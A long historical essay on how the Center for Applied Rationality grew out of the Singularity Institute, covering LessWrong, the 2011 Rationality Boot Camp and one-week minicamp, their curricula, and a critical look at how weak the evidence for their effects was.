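# The Founding of the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012

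## The Singularity Institute and the idea of training rationality, to 2010

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that teaches techniques for reasoning and decision-making, mainly at residential workshops lasting a few days. It grew out of the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, whose staff ran two experimental training camps in 2011. CFAR's four founders were Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute who recruited for its visitor programme; Julia Galef, a writer and podcast host who became CFAR's first president; Michael Smith, known as Valentine, who came from mathematics education; and Andrew Critch, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Institute, wrote most of the essays the camps drew on. Luke Muehlhauser joined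 the Institute as an intern in April 2011 and was its executive director by November. Jasen Murray handled applications from visitors in 2010 and ran the longer of the two camps.

An AI charity is an unlikely parent for a school of reasoning, and the connection takes some explaining.

### The Institute and its purpose

Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. At first they meant to build artificial intelligence themselves. The charity's tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki (the Institute took that name in 2013). In the three years after the founding, Yudkowsky came to think that a machine much more intelligent than people would not necessarily follow human morality, and the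 Institute's work came to focus on safety. By 2010 its stated purpose included improving "the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances".

Michael Vassar, the Institute's president from 2009, summarised the reasoning in a letter at the front of the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). Machines overtake people in new domains every year. If they overtake people at designing AI, they can improve their own design, and each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Intelligence could then quickly rise far beyond the human level, which Vassar called an "intelligence explosion". If the resulting agents had stable, beneficial goals, he expected enormous gains in well-being. The fear was that the most capable agents on Earth would have other goals and nobody could correct them. The Institute used the name "Friendly AI" for advanced AI whose goals are reliably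 good for people. It counted failure to build Friendly AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The Institute was tiny for an organisation with this ambition. It moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and that winter the investor Peter Thiel matched donations to it up to $100,000. A similar appeal five years later was capped at $125,000. The Institute's most visible activity was an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

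### Why its staff wrote about reasoning

The earliest recorded motive for teaching rationality was recruitment. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. He ended up writing it as blog posts. In November 2006 he and Robin Hanson, an economist, became the main writers on a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's posts there became a long, connected course on reasoning known as the Sequences, which he completed in April 2009. By then he had used them to start his own site, LessWrong, where anybody could post. The Timelines chronology dates its launch to February 2009, and the EA Forum's *LessWrong* entry to early March.

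LessWrong served the purpose intended for a book in the 2003 message. In its review of 2009 the Institute called the site a key venue for recruitment and noted that many participants in its visitor programme had first heard of the organisation there. By August 2011 the Institute was reporting that the site had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in more than twenty-five places. In February 2010 Yudkowsky began to publish *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel in which a scientifically minded Harry reasons his way through the school of magic. Several of the Institute's larger donors first came across its work through the novel.

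Another reason to train rationality was that the staff thought people who reason carelessly about advanced AI would get it wrong, and that the errors might be impossible to undo. The same 2009 review described knowledge of cognitive biases as relevant both to choosing where to give money and to the problems researchers would have to solve before anyone built a safe AI. The two motives are hard to separate in practice, because people who learned to think in the Institute's way were more likely to take its worries seriously, and so to work for it or give to it.

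### Two kinds of rationality

Yudkowsky's *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* distinguishes two senses of the word. Epistemic rationality is the skill of forming accurate beliefs. His example is someone who wrongly believes there is a bookcase in the room, walks over to fetch a book, and is disappointed. Instrumental rationality is the skill of choosing actions that achieve one's goals. A woman who wants to be at work by nine and knows the bus takes forty minutes, but leaves home at half past eight every morning, has accurate beliefs but makes choices that don't achieve her goal.

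The two skills support each other because it is hard to reach a goal while mistaken about the world, as Clearer Thinking's *What is Rationality?* points out. But the late commuter shows that a person can have one without the other, and people tend to confuse them in conversation. *Confusion over two kinds of rationality* (2012), a post on the blog Rationally Speaking, adds that the word has other uses. Economists often call an act irrational when it goes against the agent's own interest, and Hollywood treats reason as the opposite of love. LessWrong's writers intended neither meaning, and acting generously or from strong feeling is compatible with both of Yudkowsky's definitions.

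Much of what they knew about failures of reasoning came from psychological research on heuristics and biases, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began around 1970. Heuristics are mental shortcuts, and biases are the regular errors they produce. In one experiment, Kahneman and Tversky spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65, so an irrelevant number had influenced their answers. Other researchers asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and got nearly the same sum whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000. Because such errors lean in one direction, they do not cancel out when many people make them, but they are predictable enough that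 a teacher can hope to address them.

Yudkowsky had drawn that conclusion in his first post on Overcoming Bias, *The Martial Art of Rationality*, in November 2006. He thought that people share the same mental equipment and could train it as they train their muscles. Heuristics and biases research, probability theory, and parts of evolutionary and social psychology supplied the theory, but nobody had yet worked out a set of techniques for applying it to one's own thinking, or a good way to teach those techniques.

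### The sanity waterline

Yudkowsky returned to the idea of training rationality in March 2009, soon after LessWrong opened, in several essays published days apart. *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009) is about whole populations. Yudkowsky, an atheist, treated religion as a symptom, comparing it to the dead canary that warns miners of gas, since removing the canary doesn't remove the gas. He then proposed a thought experiment in which a teacher has to teach general methods of reasoning using only everyday cases, without mentioning religion or even hinting at it. Five years later, a survey compares how many of the students have lost their faith with how many have in a control group who never took the course. Yudkowsky asked what the teacher should teach.

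He proposed teaching the rules of evidence, the pressure to conform, and how to tell a real answer from one that merely stops further questions. He thought most of this would fit into a single undergraduate course with no prerequisites, yet some Nobel laureates had evidently never learned it. The "sanity waterline" is the general level of reasoning in a population. If it rose far enough, in his view, people would abandon together the particular errors they now argue about one at a time.

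Readers who do not share Yudkowsky's view of religion will reject his measure of success, and even those who do might worry that people leave a faith for reasons that have little to do with how well they reason. The experiment's design is sounder than its choice of outcome, because it has a control group and a long delay, and it tests something the teacher never taught directly.

### An art without schools

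The next essay, Yudkowsky's *A Sense That More Is Possible* (2009), turned from populations to individuals and is the closest thing CFAR has to a founding text. It opens with a complaint he had often heard, that rational people seem no happier than anyone else. Yudkowsky agreed, writing that most self-described rationalists seemed like ordinary people with one more hobbyhorse. He thought this was because they had hardly trained. A first-degree black belt, he argued, has had more systematic instruction in hitting people than any of them had had in thinking. He included himself in this, claiming to have worked out one technique, for dissolving confused questions, and saying he had no room in his life to invent a second from scratch.

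Yudkowsky gave three reasons why any city had a martial arts school but none had a "rationality dojo". First, people did not see reasoning as something to systematise and practise, with as much knowledge behind it as nuclear engineering. Second, success was hard to verify, whereas a fighter knows when a punch has landed. Third, rationalists were bad at working in groups. He ranked the first reason highest, which is slightly at odds with his statement elsewhere in the essay that the difficulty of testing was the chief obstacle.

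In existing experiments on reducing bias, students typically practised something for an hour and were tested two weeks later. Yudkowsky wanted somebody to run half of the applicants through one version of a three-month summer programme and half through another, and to survey them all after five years.

The comparison with fighting drew objections at once. In *Rational Me or We*, Hanson argued that a society becomes safe by leaving skilled violence to specialists rather than teaching everybody to fight. He suggested it might get reliable beliefs in a similar way, from institutions such as prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. One commenter answered that some skills are needed before a specialist can arrive. A bystander who knows how to restart a heart can do more than a better-trained paramedic who arrives ten minutes later. The commenter also pointed out that nobody opens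 a prediction market on a stranger's private life.

A different doubt came up in the comments on *A Sense That More Is Possible*. One reader wrote that even a foolish person can list fifty ways to improve his life, most of which would work if he did them, so people might lack willpower more than reasoning. Yudkowsky agreed that there ought to be an art of getting oneself to act. He compared it to kicking, and said he had so far learned only to punch. His answer meant that a school of rationality would have to teach instrumental skills that he had written comparatively little about, and the organisers of the later camps took this seriously.

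### Three levels of verification

Yudkowsky expected a school of rationality to go bad unless it could test its results, and LessWrong's *Rationality Verification* page gives two precedents he had in mind. The first was martial arts, whose masters once fought real duels. After the duels stopped, a school could survive for generations on charisma and good stories, and its students discovered that their training didn't work only when they met a real fighter. The second was psychotherapy, where, as he saw it, ambitious practitioners had won prestige by founding new schools, although studies could find no difference in how well the schools worked. Some readers thought this was out of date, because cognitive behavioural therapy had beaten its rivals in randomised trials, and Yudkowsky added a note saying that he too remembered hearing of such evidence. The correction doesn't weaken his argument,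 because therapy improved where people ran trials.

In *3 Levels of Rationality Verification*, dated 15 March 2009, he sorted possible tests by what they are good for.

A reputational test is a real-world problem that a teacher or school has to face publicly, such as running a hedge fund. It exposes frauds, but it cannot show which part of the teaching caused a success.

An experimental test is one that a researcher can give to a hundred students to compare two teaching methods. It can be crude, because the noise in individual results averages out across the group. Asking people to rate their own happiness from one to ten, for example, is a noisy measure of any single person, but researchers built a science of happiness on such questions.

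An organisational test has to work even when people have a reason to cheat. If an employer hired people based on their answers to the happiness question, many applicants would answer ten. Entrance examinations and university degrees are organisational tests, and a black belt in rationality would be one too. Such a test must also be accurate for each individual, because an error about one candidate can't be averaged out.

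Yudkowsky had no test to offer at any of the three levels and asked his readers for ideas, even stupid ones. They left more than two hundred comments. One proposed that respected members of the site should occasionally publish something persuasive and false, with points for whoever caught it. Another reader pointed out that on a controversial subject nobody could tell a planted error from an honest one. Several people argued that only a surprise test would mean much, because an announced one shows how well people reason when they are trying to. Someone else suggested giving students an unfamiliar subject and seeing how fast they learned it, but a reply noted that this might simply reward fast learners. The experimental level mattered most for a new school because teachers could use it to decide which exercises to keep. It required only a rough measure and enough students.

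### The Visiting Fellows Program

While this discussion went on, the Institute was already bringing people in. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, south of San Francisco, with a list of projects meant to reduce existential risk. This became the Visiting Fellows Program, which then took people year-round for between a week and three months. The Institute paid no stipend but covered room, board and, where necessary, airfare. Living expenses came to just under $1,000 a month per fellow. In return, the fellows worked on decision theory (the mathematical study of choice), drafted academic papers on AI risk, and improved LessWrong's reference pages.

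Salamon handled much of the recruiting. An early notice, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, listed many useful talents but required only that applicants be capable, rational and interested in helping to reduce existential risk. Applicants were thus expected to be rational already. They might well become more so, and Salamon wrote that working with this crowd had felt like learning to think, but the learning came from the people and the work. The calls for applicants offered no course of instruction.

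Former fellows spoke warmly of the visiting fellows programme. One of them, in the comments on *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, reported having learned "a hell of a lot" and having gained a real understanding of existential risk and AI. But this was praise for teaching in the Institute's own subject, from someone the Institute had chosen and housed. It gives little idea of whether anyone's general reasoning improved, which no one had set out to measure. In the spring of 2011, after more than a year of the programme, the staff announced in *Rationality Boot Camp* a different kind of programme for that summer, with ten weeks of deliberate training in mental skills and experiments on the participants to find out which exercises worked.

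## The ten-week Rationality Boot Camp of 2011

Jasen Murray announced the programme on LessWrong in March 2011 and gave readers until 8 April to apply. The Boot Camp would run six days a week for ten weeks, from early June to mid-August. The Singularity Institute would cover room, board and airfare and charge no fee, because this was an experiment. A commenter on *Rationality Boot Camp* asked whether the load would be full-time or all-consuming, and was told "Definitely all-consuming."

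The Institute was spending about $15,000 a month on its visiting fellows, according to February 2011 notes on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2011). Ten weeks at that rate would be about $35,000 before airfare, a large sum for a charity that spent around $500,000 a year. The announcement did not specify the number of places. One commenter expected ten to fifteen participants, and one participant shared a house with ten other people.

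Applicants had to have read at least some of the Sequences, and Murray warned that he might assign more and turn away anyone who arrived without reading them. He also wanted people who had already shown high productivity and good epistemic rationality. The camp would therefore select for some of the qualities its organisers hoped to teach, which makes it harder to credit the training with what participants did later.

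### The plan

Murray called it the kind of programme that universities "would run if they actually wanted to teach you how to think". Participants would do any reading beforehand and spend the ten weeks practising.

Some of the skills were familiar from LessWrong, such as taking into account what other people know and betting at the right odds. To bet at the right odds, someone who is 80 per cent sure of a claim should be willing to risk four dollars to win one, and over many such bets should win about four times in five.

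The plan also included mindfulness meditation and Rejection Therapy, in which people make requests they expect others to refuse. Murray hoped these would teach focus, non-attachment and social courage, which he thought "formidable rationalists" also needed. Drawing lessons would train participants to notice details they had previously missed, and show them that they could do something that had looked like a mysterious superpower. The group would play new games every few days to get used to novelty and practise learning. At the end, some participants would go to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, for training in desert survival and "living in an emotionally positive community".

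This seems to respond to a complaint Yudkowsky had accepted two years earlier, that people often know what would improve their lives but don't do it. Little of it has to do with cognitive bias.

### Objections and replies

The most thorough criticism came from the commenter Vaniver, who wanted the project to succeed but doubted that it would. Assuming eleven-hour days, as in US Army basic training, Vaniver counted 660 hours to fill. A standard college course has about 42 hours of class, so the organisers would need a course and a half of material every week. Physical drills can take up that much time, but Vaniver saw no reason to think mental exercises could. Participants would also give up the $5,280 they could have earned in those hours at California's minimum wage.

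The estimate turned out to be too high. One participant later recalled three to six hours of rationality sessions a day, or 180 to 360 hours over sixty days. That is still as much class time as four to eight college courses, and the teachers had never taught this material for anywhere near that long.

Vaniver proposed starting with shorter camps. A one-week camp would expose many of the practical problems, and people with jobs could get leave for a two-week one. Short camps would also make better experiments, because one group could learn drawing for an hour a day over two weeks while another learned it in four long blocks over two days. Several readers said they would gladly come for a week or two but could not give up a summer. A married engineer wrote that the ten-week format seemed to suit only students, the unemployed, and people with unusually flexible jobs.

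The Institute soon added a one-week camp, to run from 28 May to 4 June. Its announcement, *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, gave as one reason that the full Boot Camp was "too long for many". The short camp hardly served as a trial for the long one, because the long camp's classes began four days after the short one ended, which left the staff far too little time to redesign a ten-week programme.

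Vaniver also asked how the organisers had chosen the curriculum, what they had considered instead of drawing, and how they had divided the time between building confidence and building rationality. "I don't see enough reason to accept your judgment on this issue," Vaniver wrote. The closest thing to an answer was that the idea had come partly from Betty Edwards's *Drawing on the Right Side of the Brain*, which would also supply most of the exercises. One reader thought the book's brain theory was dubious and its exercises were good, though largely traditional. Another, who was learning from it at 28, said that it felt like "using a cheat code". That is some support for drawing as a way to build confidence, but nobody offered evidence that people reason better after learning to draw.

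The military model bothered people more. Murray had written that he meant the name "quite literally", and that participants would rise, meditate, cook, eat, study and exercise together. One commenter quoted a description of army recruit training as conditioning, in which recruits "partially submerge their individuality for the good of their unit". Vaniver wondered why the organisers had taken soldiers as their model when monks also live communally and their discipline is more obviously mental. A former visiting fellow, who had discussed the plans with Murray but did not speak for him, replied that the name was only supposed to suggest organisation, discipline and intensity. The fellow said the course was meant to help people do hard things despite fear and self-doubt, not to cause suffering.

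The organisers had not settled the related question of whether participants could refuse an exercise. One reader, who had a firm policy of never feeling obliged to do anything they had not specifically agreed to, asked whether this would get a person sent home. The organisers suggested telling serious candidates as much as possible about the activities in advance, then giving each of them a fixed number of "outs", each good for skipping one activity. The advance information is a safeguard, but participants could use up their outs. Another reader pointed out that an exercise might be harmless for most people and too much for one, and asked how the staff would notice, but no one answered.

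One admiring reader thought that ten weeks of intense socialising with people concerned about existential risk was "more than enough to create long-term loyalty to the cause". Perhaps this comment should have worried the organisers most. If it was right, the camp could succeed as recruitment whether or not anyone learned to think better, and the two kinds of success would look much alike from outside.

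### A/B tests on ten people

Murray told applicants, "We're going to run A/B tests on you." An A/B test randomly divides people into two groups, gives each group a different version of something, and compares the outcomes. Murray said the results would show which activities worked best and "begin the tradition of evidence-based rationality training". Yudkowsky had called for this sort of experiment in 2009, though he had imagined a hundred students.

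A test that compares two teaching methods on ten people can reliably detect only very large effects. Suppose five people learn to estimate quantities by one method and five by another, and all ten then take the same quiz. There are 252 ways to divide ten people into two groups of five. If the methods are equally good, all of these are equally likely, and the five best scores all fall in the same group in only two of them. That result would be decent evidence that one method was better.

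A standard significance test on two groups of five has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap between the averages is at least about two standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary). That is roughly the gap in average height between men and women, and teaching methods rarely differ by so much. Half a standard deviation would be a respectable gain for a new way of teaching, and detecting it with the same reliability takes about 64 people in each group.

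A small group can yield more information if each person tries both methods in random order, because differences between people then matter less. But this works best when the effects of the first method wear off before the second begins, and the effects of a useful lesson should last. Participants who share a house will also tell each other what they learned. If the staff compared twenty pairs of exercises at the usual 5% significance threshold, they should expect about one false winner by chance. Ten people could still have told the organisers a good deal informally, such as which instructions confused everybody and which techniques people were still using a month later.

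A commenter with training in education also questioned what the Institute would measure, fearing that "evidence-based" would turn out to be a slogan. The commenter gave the example of No Child Left Behind, the American law that made schools accountable for test results. Mathematics tests under that law checked whether pupils could solve tidy problems, but not whether they could recognise a mathematical problem in a messy situation. Tests of rationality might miss even more, because someone who is good at untangling confused questions may be no good at changing his own behaviour. The commenter asked whether the Institute had guarded against this. The organisers did not answer, nor did they answer another reader who asked who would oversee the tests and how the overseers would avoid bias.

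### The first days

Classes began in Berkeley on Wednesday 8 June, in the rented house where the one-week camp had just ended. John Faben, a participant, described the first three days of classes in *The first four days* (2011), on a blog he started for the group. He wrote that Sunday, partly from memory, and warned that he might already have tidied up the story. He had read all of LessWrong, so much of the material was familiar to him.

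There were two or three sessions a day, and the group was also to meditate for half an hour daily. Murray opened by talking about meditation for about an hour. The group then practised attending to their breath, physical sensations, thoughts and emotions. Faben found the last two by far the hardest. The next session was on nonviolent communication, a method of saying what one observes and feels without passing judgement. The presenter made strong claims for it, and Faben was worried to read on Wikipedia that few published studies supported them. By Sunday he had not noticed anyone in the house mention its principles.

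On Thursday they did Rejection Therapy in the streets of Berkeley. Faben asked several people to swap T-shirts with him and asked for free ice cream in at least three ice cream shops. The exercise was supposed to recalibrate a fear of refusal left over from life in small tribes. Faben seemed an ideal subject, since he had recently been unwilling to bother a pharmacist with a question about mosquito bites, but he had very little trouble with the game. He enjoyed it and doubted that it was useful. His experience suggests that making silly requests as an exercise may not provoke the fear people feel when they ask for something they really want. Partly for this reason, a commenter on the March announcement who had done similar exercises had advised asking only for things one really wanted. Some participants asked strangers for money, which Faben disliked because he did not want strangers asking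 him for money.

Anna Salamon taught that day's other session with cards from a trivia game, whose answers nobody could be expected to know, such as the year a woman first orbited the Earth. In the updating game, everyone guessed privately, shared their guesses and reasons, guessed again, and then checked the answer. The game was meant to show players how it feels to change their minds by the right amount, and Faben found that he changed his too little. In another game, pairs defended their guesses in heated argument to learn how it feels to rationalise. Faben and his partner could not do it, because neither could pretend to care about a question they could look up on Wikipedia in seconds. He thought he had since caught himself rationalising about other things.

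On Friday Luke Muehlhauser had people stare into each other's eyes for fifteen minutes, an exercise borrowed from Scientology. Faben looked away five times and could not see the point. Muehlhauser later explained in the comments that people should be able to hold strong eye contact when it is useful to them, such as when listening. In the next exercise, which Faben valued most, participants stated a belief and then gave the actual reasons they held it, rather than arguments that it was true. For example, Faben believed that the text on his screen was Arial because he remembered disliking the previous font and clicking a button to change it. He found the exercise much harder with beliefs he cared about, but called it "quite illuminating" and kept practising it. Andrew Critch, who wrote on LessWrong as Academian, ended the day with a class on how people can make themselves want what they would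 like to want. Faben found it plausible but had not yet tried it.

Faben does not mention anyone dividing the group to compare two versions of an exercise. Nobody kept proper records of the updating game, which he thought was probably a mistake. The game would have been among the easiest parts of the programme to measure, because every card produced two guesses per person and had a correct answer. He also could not judge how much he had improved at giving concrete examples, because he did not know how good he had been before.

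Salamon thanked Faben for the summary and suggested that he throw himself into each exercise first and judge it afterwards. People who keep wondering whether a course is silly, she wrote, find it harder to change how they think. She added that if the camp worked, it would be because participants actively shaped it to improve their own learning. This is sensible advice to a student, but it causes trouble for the experiment because a teacher can then blame any failure on the student's attitude. Yudkowsky had wanted tests precisely to stop schools from making that excuse. Another commenter went further and accused Faben of "gunning for the nocebo effect", meaning that his low expectations would themselves make the exercises fail. Salamon did say that critiques were welcome, and that the staff were running the camp mostly to learn how to run such programmes.

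Faben expected to benefit from the summer, though more from living with bright people who wanted to learn how to think than from the lessons.

### After the summer

Later classes covered cognitive behavioural therapy, more nonviolent communication, a week of drawing, and Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts. Another participant later recalled classes on probability, microeconomics, memory, persuasion and fashion, and conversations with Michael Vassar. This person still used much of the material fairly regularly and seemed to be more successful than before, but did not know whether the camp was the cause, and there was no comparison group that could have shown whether it was.

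In March the organisers had promised to write a detailed curriculum and a postmortem for their own use, and expected to make most or all of it public. They appear to have published neither document, nor the results of any A/B test. In August the fundraising appeal *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* listed Muehlhauser's teaching at the "nine-week" Boot Camp among his achievements, so the programme may have been a week shorter than planned. The survey figures Salamon gave in the comments on that appeal came from the one-week camp. Staff used data from both camps when they began work on a new curriculum, but it is unclear what the Boot Camp data consisted of.

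The silence left one LessWrong reader who had wanted to attend unsure whether the Boot Camp had taken place, been cancelled, or turned into the shorter camp. The reader said so in September in *Rationality Boot [Mini]Camp… night class style?*, which proposed an evening course. Muehlhauser replied with plans for a separate rationality organisation, which might offer three-hour introductions, weekend camps and internet courses. Murray had hoped to hold several programmes like the Boot Camp every year if the first went well, but the Institute never ran a second.

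## The first one-week minicamp, May to June 2011

The house that the Singularity Institute rented for the Boot Camp came with a free week at the start, which Anna Salamon called "a bit of a windfall". Readers had just been asking for something shorter than ten weeks, so the staff used the week for a one-week camp. They gave about a month's notice, which several readers said was too little for people who had to book time off work or fly in from another continent.

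The camp ran in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June 2011. The Institute charged nothing for tuition, room or board, hoping that some participants would go on to work on existential risk or pay for others to do so. Most participants paid for their own travel, but a few received help with flights. One applicant, who expected to be rejected for being older and not having gone to college, donated $275 so that somebody else could fly in. The staff accepted this applicant.

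According to *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, the Institute received 112 applications for just over 20 places. The Boot Camp had ten places. Salamon had told readers that a surplus of good applicants would be a reason to run the programme again, so there was already a case for a second minicamp before the first one began.

### Sixteen sessions in eight days

The plan was for sixteen three-hour sessions, two a day. That is 48 hours of teaching, slightly more than a standard college course. Eight sessions were on rationality, five on social effectiveness and three on existential risk. Between sessions there would be shared meals, football, poker, karaoke and trips around the Bay Area. Participants could also book individual meetings about their careers, starting a local LessWrong group, or getting involved in existential risk work.

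In the rationality sessions, participants were to list their strengths and weaknesses as reasoners, write out their goals, and practise techniques such as Fermi calculations, which are rough estimates made by multiplying simpler guesses. They were also to apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much evidence should change a belief, to everyday questions, and to look for fungibility, meaning cases where one resource can replace another, as when someone pays for a taxi to save an hour.

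Luke Muehlhauser taught social effectiveness, which covered body language, clothes and social courage and included trips to clothing stores. Before the minicamp, he promised not to repeat the popular claim that 55 per cent of communication is body language and only 7 per cent is words, a misreading of two studies from 1967. The sessions on existential risk were to cover the dangers of AI, other risks, and what people could do about them.

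Salamon, Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani were the advertised instructors, and Andrew Critch taught a few sessions near the beginning. Eliezer Yudkowsky visited. One participant remembered him saying that he had almost no involvement in the minicamp, and thought he seemed somewhat sceptical of it.

### A lesson in full: the value of information

When readers later asked for an example of what the camp taught, an organiser chose a session called "Value of Information", which many participants had liked. The term comes from decision analysis, and LessWrong's *Value of Information* page defines it as how much answering a question helps someone improve a decision. The session covered how to calculate this value, then had participants practise noticing how much something costs, how long it lasts and how often it happens.

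Suppose a woman is considering a used car priced at $5,000. If the car is sound, it is worth $6,000 to her, so she gains $1,000. But there is a 20 per cent chance that it has a hidden fault costing $3,000 to repair, in which case she loses $2,000. If she has to decide now, the expected value of buying is 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $2,000 = $400. Not buying is worth $0, so she should buy.

A mechanic offers to inspect the car for $100. To decide whether to accept, she can first imagine an inspection that is never wrong. She would then buy the car if it was sound and walk away if it was not, which has an expected value of 0.8 × $1,000 = $800. That is $400 better than deciding now, so no inspection can be worth more than $400 to her. Richard de Neufville, in a lecture at MIT, calls the imaginary perfect test a "Cassandra machine", after the prophetess in Greek myth. No such test exists, but the calculation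 is simple, and she can use it to rule out any test that costs more than $400.

At $100 the mechanic passes this first check, but he makes mistakes. Suppose he catches three faults out of four and wrongly fails one sound car in ten. There are four possibilities:

| Car | Mechanic's report | Chance | Result if she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pass | 72% | +$1,000 |
| Sound | Fail | 8% | +$1,000 |
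| Faulty | Pass | 5% | −$2,000 |
| Faulty | Fail | 15% | −$2,000 |

If she buys only when the car passes, her expected gain is 0.72 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $2,000 = $620. She should walk away when it fails, because the two "fail" rows add up to 0.08 × $1,000 − 0.15 × $2,000 = −$220. The inspection raises her expected gain by $220, from $400 to $620, and costs $100, so she should pay for it.

The inspection has value only because a bad report would change her mind. If the chance of a fault were 2 per cent, even a perfect inspection would save her 0.02 × $2,000 = $40 on average, so she should turn it down at $100.

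How often a decision comes up can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose an unfamiliar route to work has a one in four chance of being five minutes faster, and finding out takes ten minutes. Someone who makes the trip 440 times a year can expect to save 0.25 × 5 × 440 = 550 minutes, or about nine hours, by trying it. With only two trips a year, the expected saving is two and a half minutes, which doesn't justify spending ten minutes to find out.

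### The exit survey

On the last day participants filled in an anonymous survey. The organisers asked them to be honest, explaining that accurate answers would be more helpful than positive ones. Salamon published the main results in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), her advertisement for the next round of camps. Each question began with "Zero to ten".

| Question | Median | Mean |
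|---|---|---|
| "are you glad you came?" | 10 | 9.3 |
| "will your life go significantly differently because you came to mini-camp?" | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| "has your epistemic rationality improved?" | 7 | 6.9 |
| "are you more motivated to learn epistemic rationality…?" | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| "have you become more skilled at modifying your emotions and dispositions?" | 7 | 6.3 |
| "are you more motivated to modify your emotions and dispositions…?" | 9 | 8.3 |
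| "have you gained social skills since coming?" | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| "did you like spending time with the other participants?" | 9 | 8.8 |

At least half of the participants gave the top mark for being glad they came. Salamon wrote that the answer about their lives going differently had most pleasantly surprised her. The mean is below the median on every question, which suggests that a few people gave much lower marks than the rest. Participants also reported a bigger increase in motivation than in skill, both for epistemic rationality and for managing their emotions.

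One reader objected that ratings out of ten are useless because people give about a seven to almost anything. An organiser partly agreed, saying that feedback scores at the group's weekly sessions hardly varied, even when people visibly enjoyed some sessions more than others. If people give a seven by default, the scores of around seven for better reasoning and emotional skill are weak evidence of improvement. The 9.3 for being glad to have come is harder to explain this way.

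A bigger problem is that the survey had no comparison group. It cannot show what would have happened to the same people if they had stayed at home, or spent the week at another retreat with two dozen people they liked. Its timing also strongly favoured positive answers, because participants had just given up a week and in many cases paid for a flight. One commenter pointed out that people in that position want to justify the expense and do not want to seem disloyal to their new friends, even in their own minds. Anonymity can make participants more candid with the organisers, but it does not correct for what they have persuaded themselves to believe.

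Critch thought the sceptics were asking for too much. In *Mini-camp was indeed awesome, and so was Luke (just add Bayes)*, he asked readers whether the enthusiastic testimonials, his own post, and the Institute's wish to keep Muehlhauser on were more likely if the camp had succeeded or if it had failed. He admitted that the sample was probably biased.

In the best reply, a commenter thought it was already proven that the camp was well run and that people enjoyed it, felt it had helped, and left full of enthusiasm. The commenter treated measurable effects, such as more accurate judgements or more success in life, as a separate claim that more testimonials would do little to support, because almost every self-help camp gets glowing reviews and most self-help doesn't work.

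The reply is right, and Bayes' theorem shows why. Suppose that 20 out of 100 camps have lasting effects, and that 95 per cent of those 20 get glowing reviews, as do 90 per cent of the other 80. Then 19 effective camps and 72 ineffective ones have glowing reviews. Someone who learns that a camp has glowing reviews should raise the probability that it has lasting effects from 20 per cent to 19 in 91, or about 21 per cent.

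A second commenter suspected that even Christian retreats do people some measurable good, because people rise to the expectations of those around them. If so, proof that participants' lives had improved would not show that the rationality lessons were responsible. To find that out, the Institute would have had to compare the minicamp with an equally friendly week about something else.

### The follow-up study

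Before the camp, participants and a comparison group filled in a long anonymous survey about their income, happiness, anxiety and relationships. The staff planned to give both groups the same survey a year later. Salamon explained that they chose to wait because better social skills and career plans take time to turn into income.

The comparison group was made up of people who passed the first round of screening but not the last. The staff had discussed choosing at random among the good applicants but decided to admit the 25 they most wanted. One commenter replied that the chosen group might well do better over the year because the staff had picked people with more potential. Salamon acknowledged this drawback, but the staff had also marked which rejected applicants came closest to getting in. If those people did about as well over the year as the other rejected applicants, that would be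 some reason to think the selection had not mattered much. This was a sensible precaution, but there were only a handful of close calls, so a few unusual incomes could distort the result.

Muehlhauser planned a blind test of his lessons on clothes, which may have been the only one planned for any subject at the camp. Participants sent him photographs of themselves from before and after they changed how they dressed, and he planned to ask strangers in the street which they preferred, without saying which was which.

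Meanwhile, the Institute was telling donors that the minicamp had been "wildly successful". The commenter Silas Barta repeatedly asked for the evidence, and the argument grew heated. Muehlhauser eventually offered to call the camp "well-reviewed" instead, and to add that evidence about its effects was still to come. By March 2012 nobody was working on the follow-up. An organiser announced that a participant had volunteered to do it, but then clarified that the volunteer was following up the Boot Camp. The minicamp's follow-up would have to wait until the Institute hired an assistant.

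### Testimonials and complaints

The organisers also invited participants to write testimonials. Matt Elder called himself "a more powerful person than I was a week ago". Ben Hoffman wrote that trying things out and testing his beliefs had become normal for him, though he advised against coming just before a busy week. David Jones thought the camp had broken down what he had always called common sense into separate skills he could work on one at a time. Participants who chose to write a testimonial were probably happier with the camp than those who didn't.

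When a reader asked in March 2012 to see negative comments too, Salamon posted the anonymous answers to the survey's question about what had not worked. One reader thought the problems would not be very hard to fix. Several participants then added their own criticisms in the same discussion.

GuySrinivasan enjoyed the week as much as his best one-week holidays, but wrote that it became increasingly disorganised towards the end because, as he recalled, the instructors kept revising their plans. He also thought there was far too much material and too little practice. Another participant agreed that most of the useful techniques had come early, and said people could absorb only so much without time to use it. Others complained about the large number of students or about particular sessions, though one added that other people had valued the sessions he or she had not.

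Two participants criticised the rationalising game, which John Faben and his partner could not do at the Boot Camp a few days later. GuySrinivasan said it felt like playing a game and nothing like catching himself rationalising.

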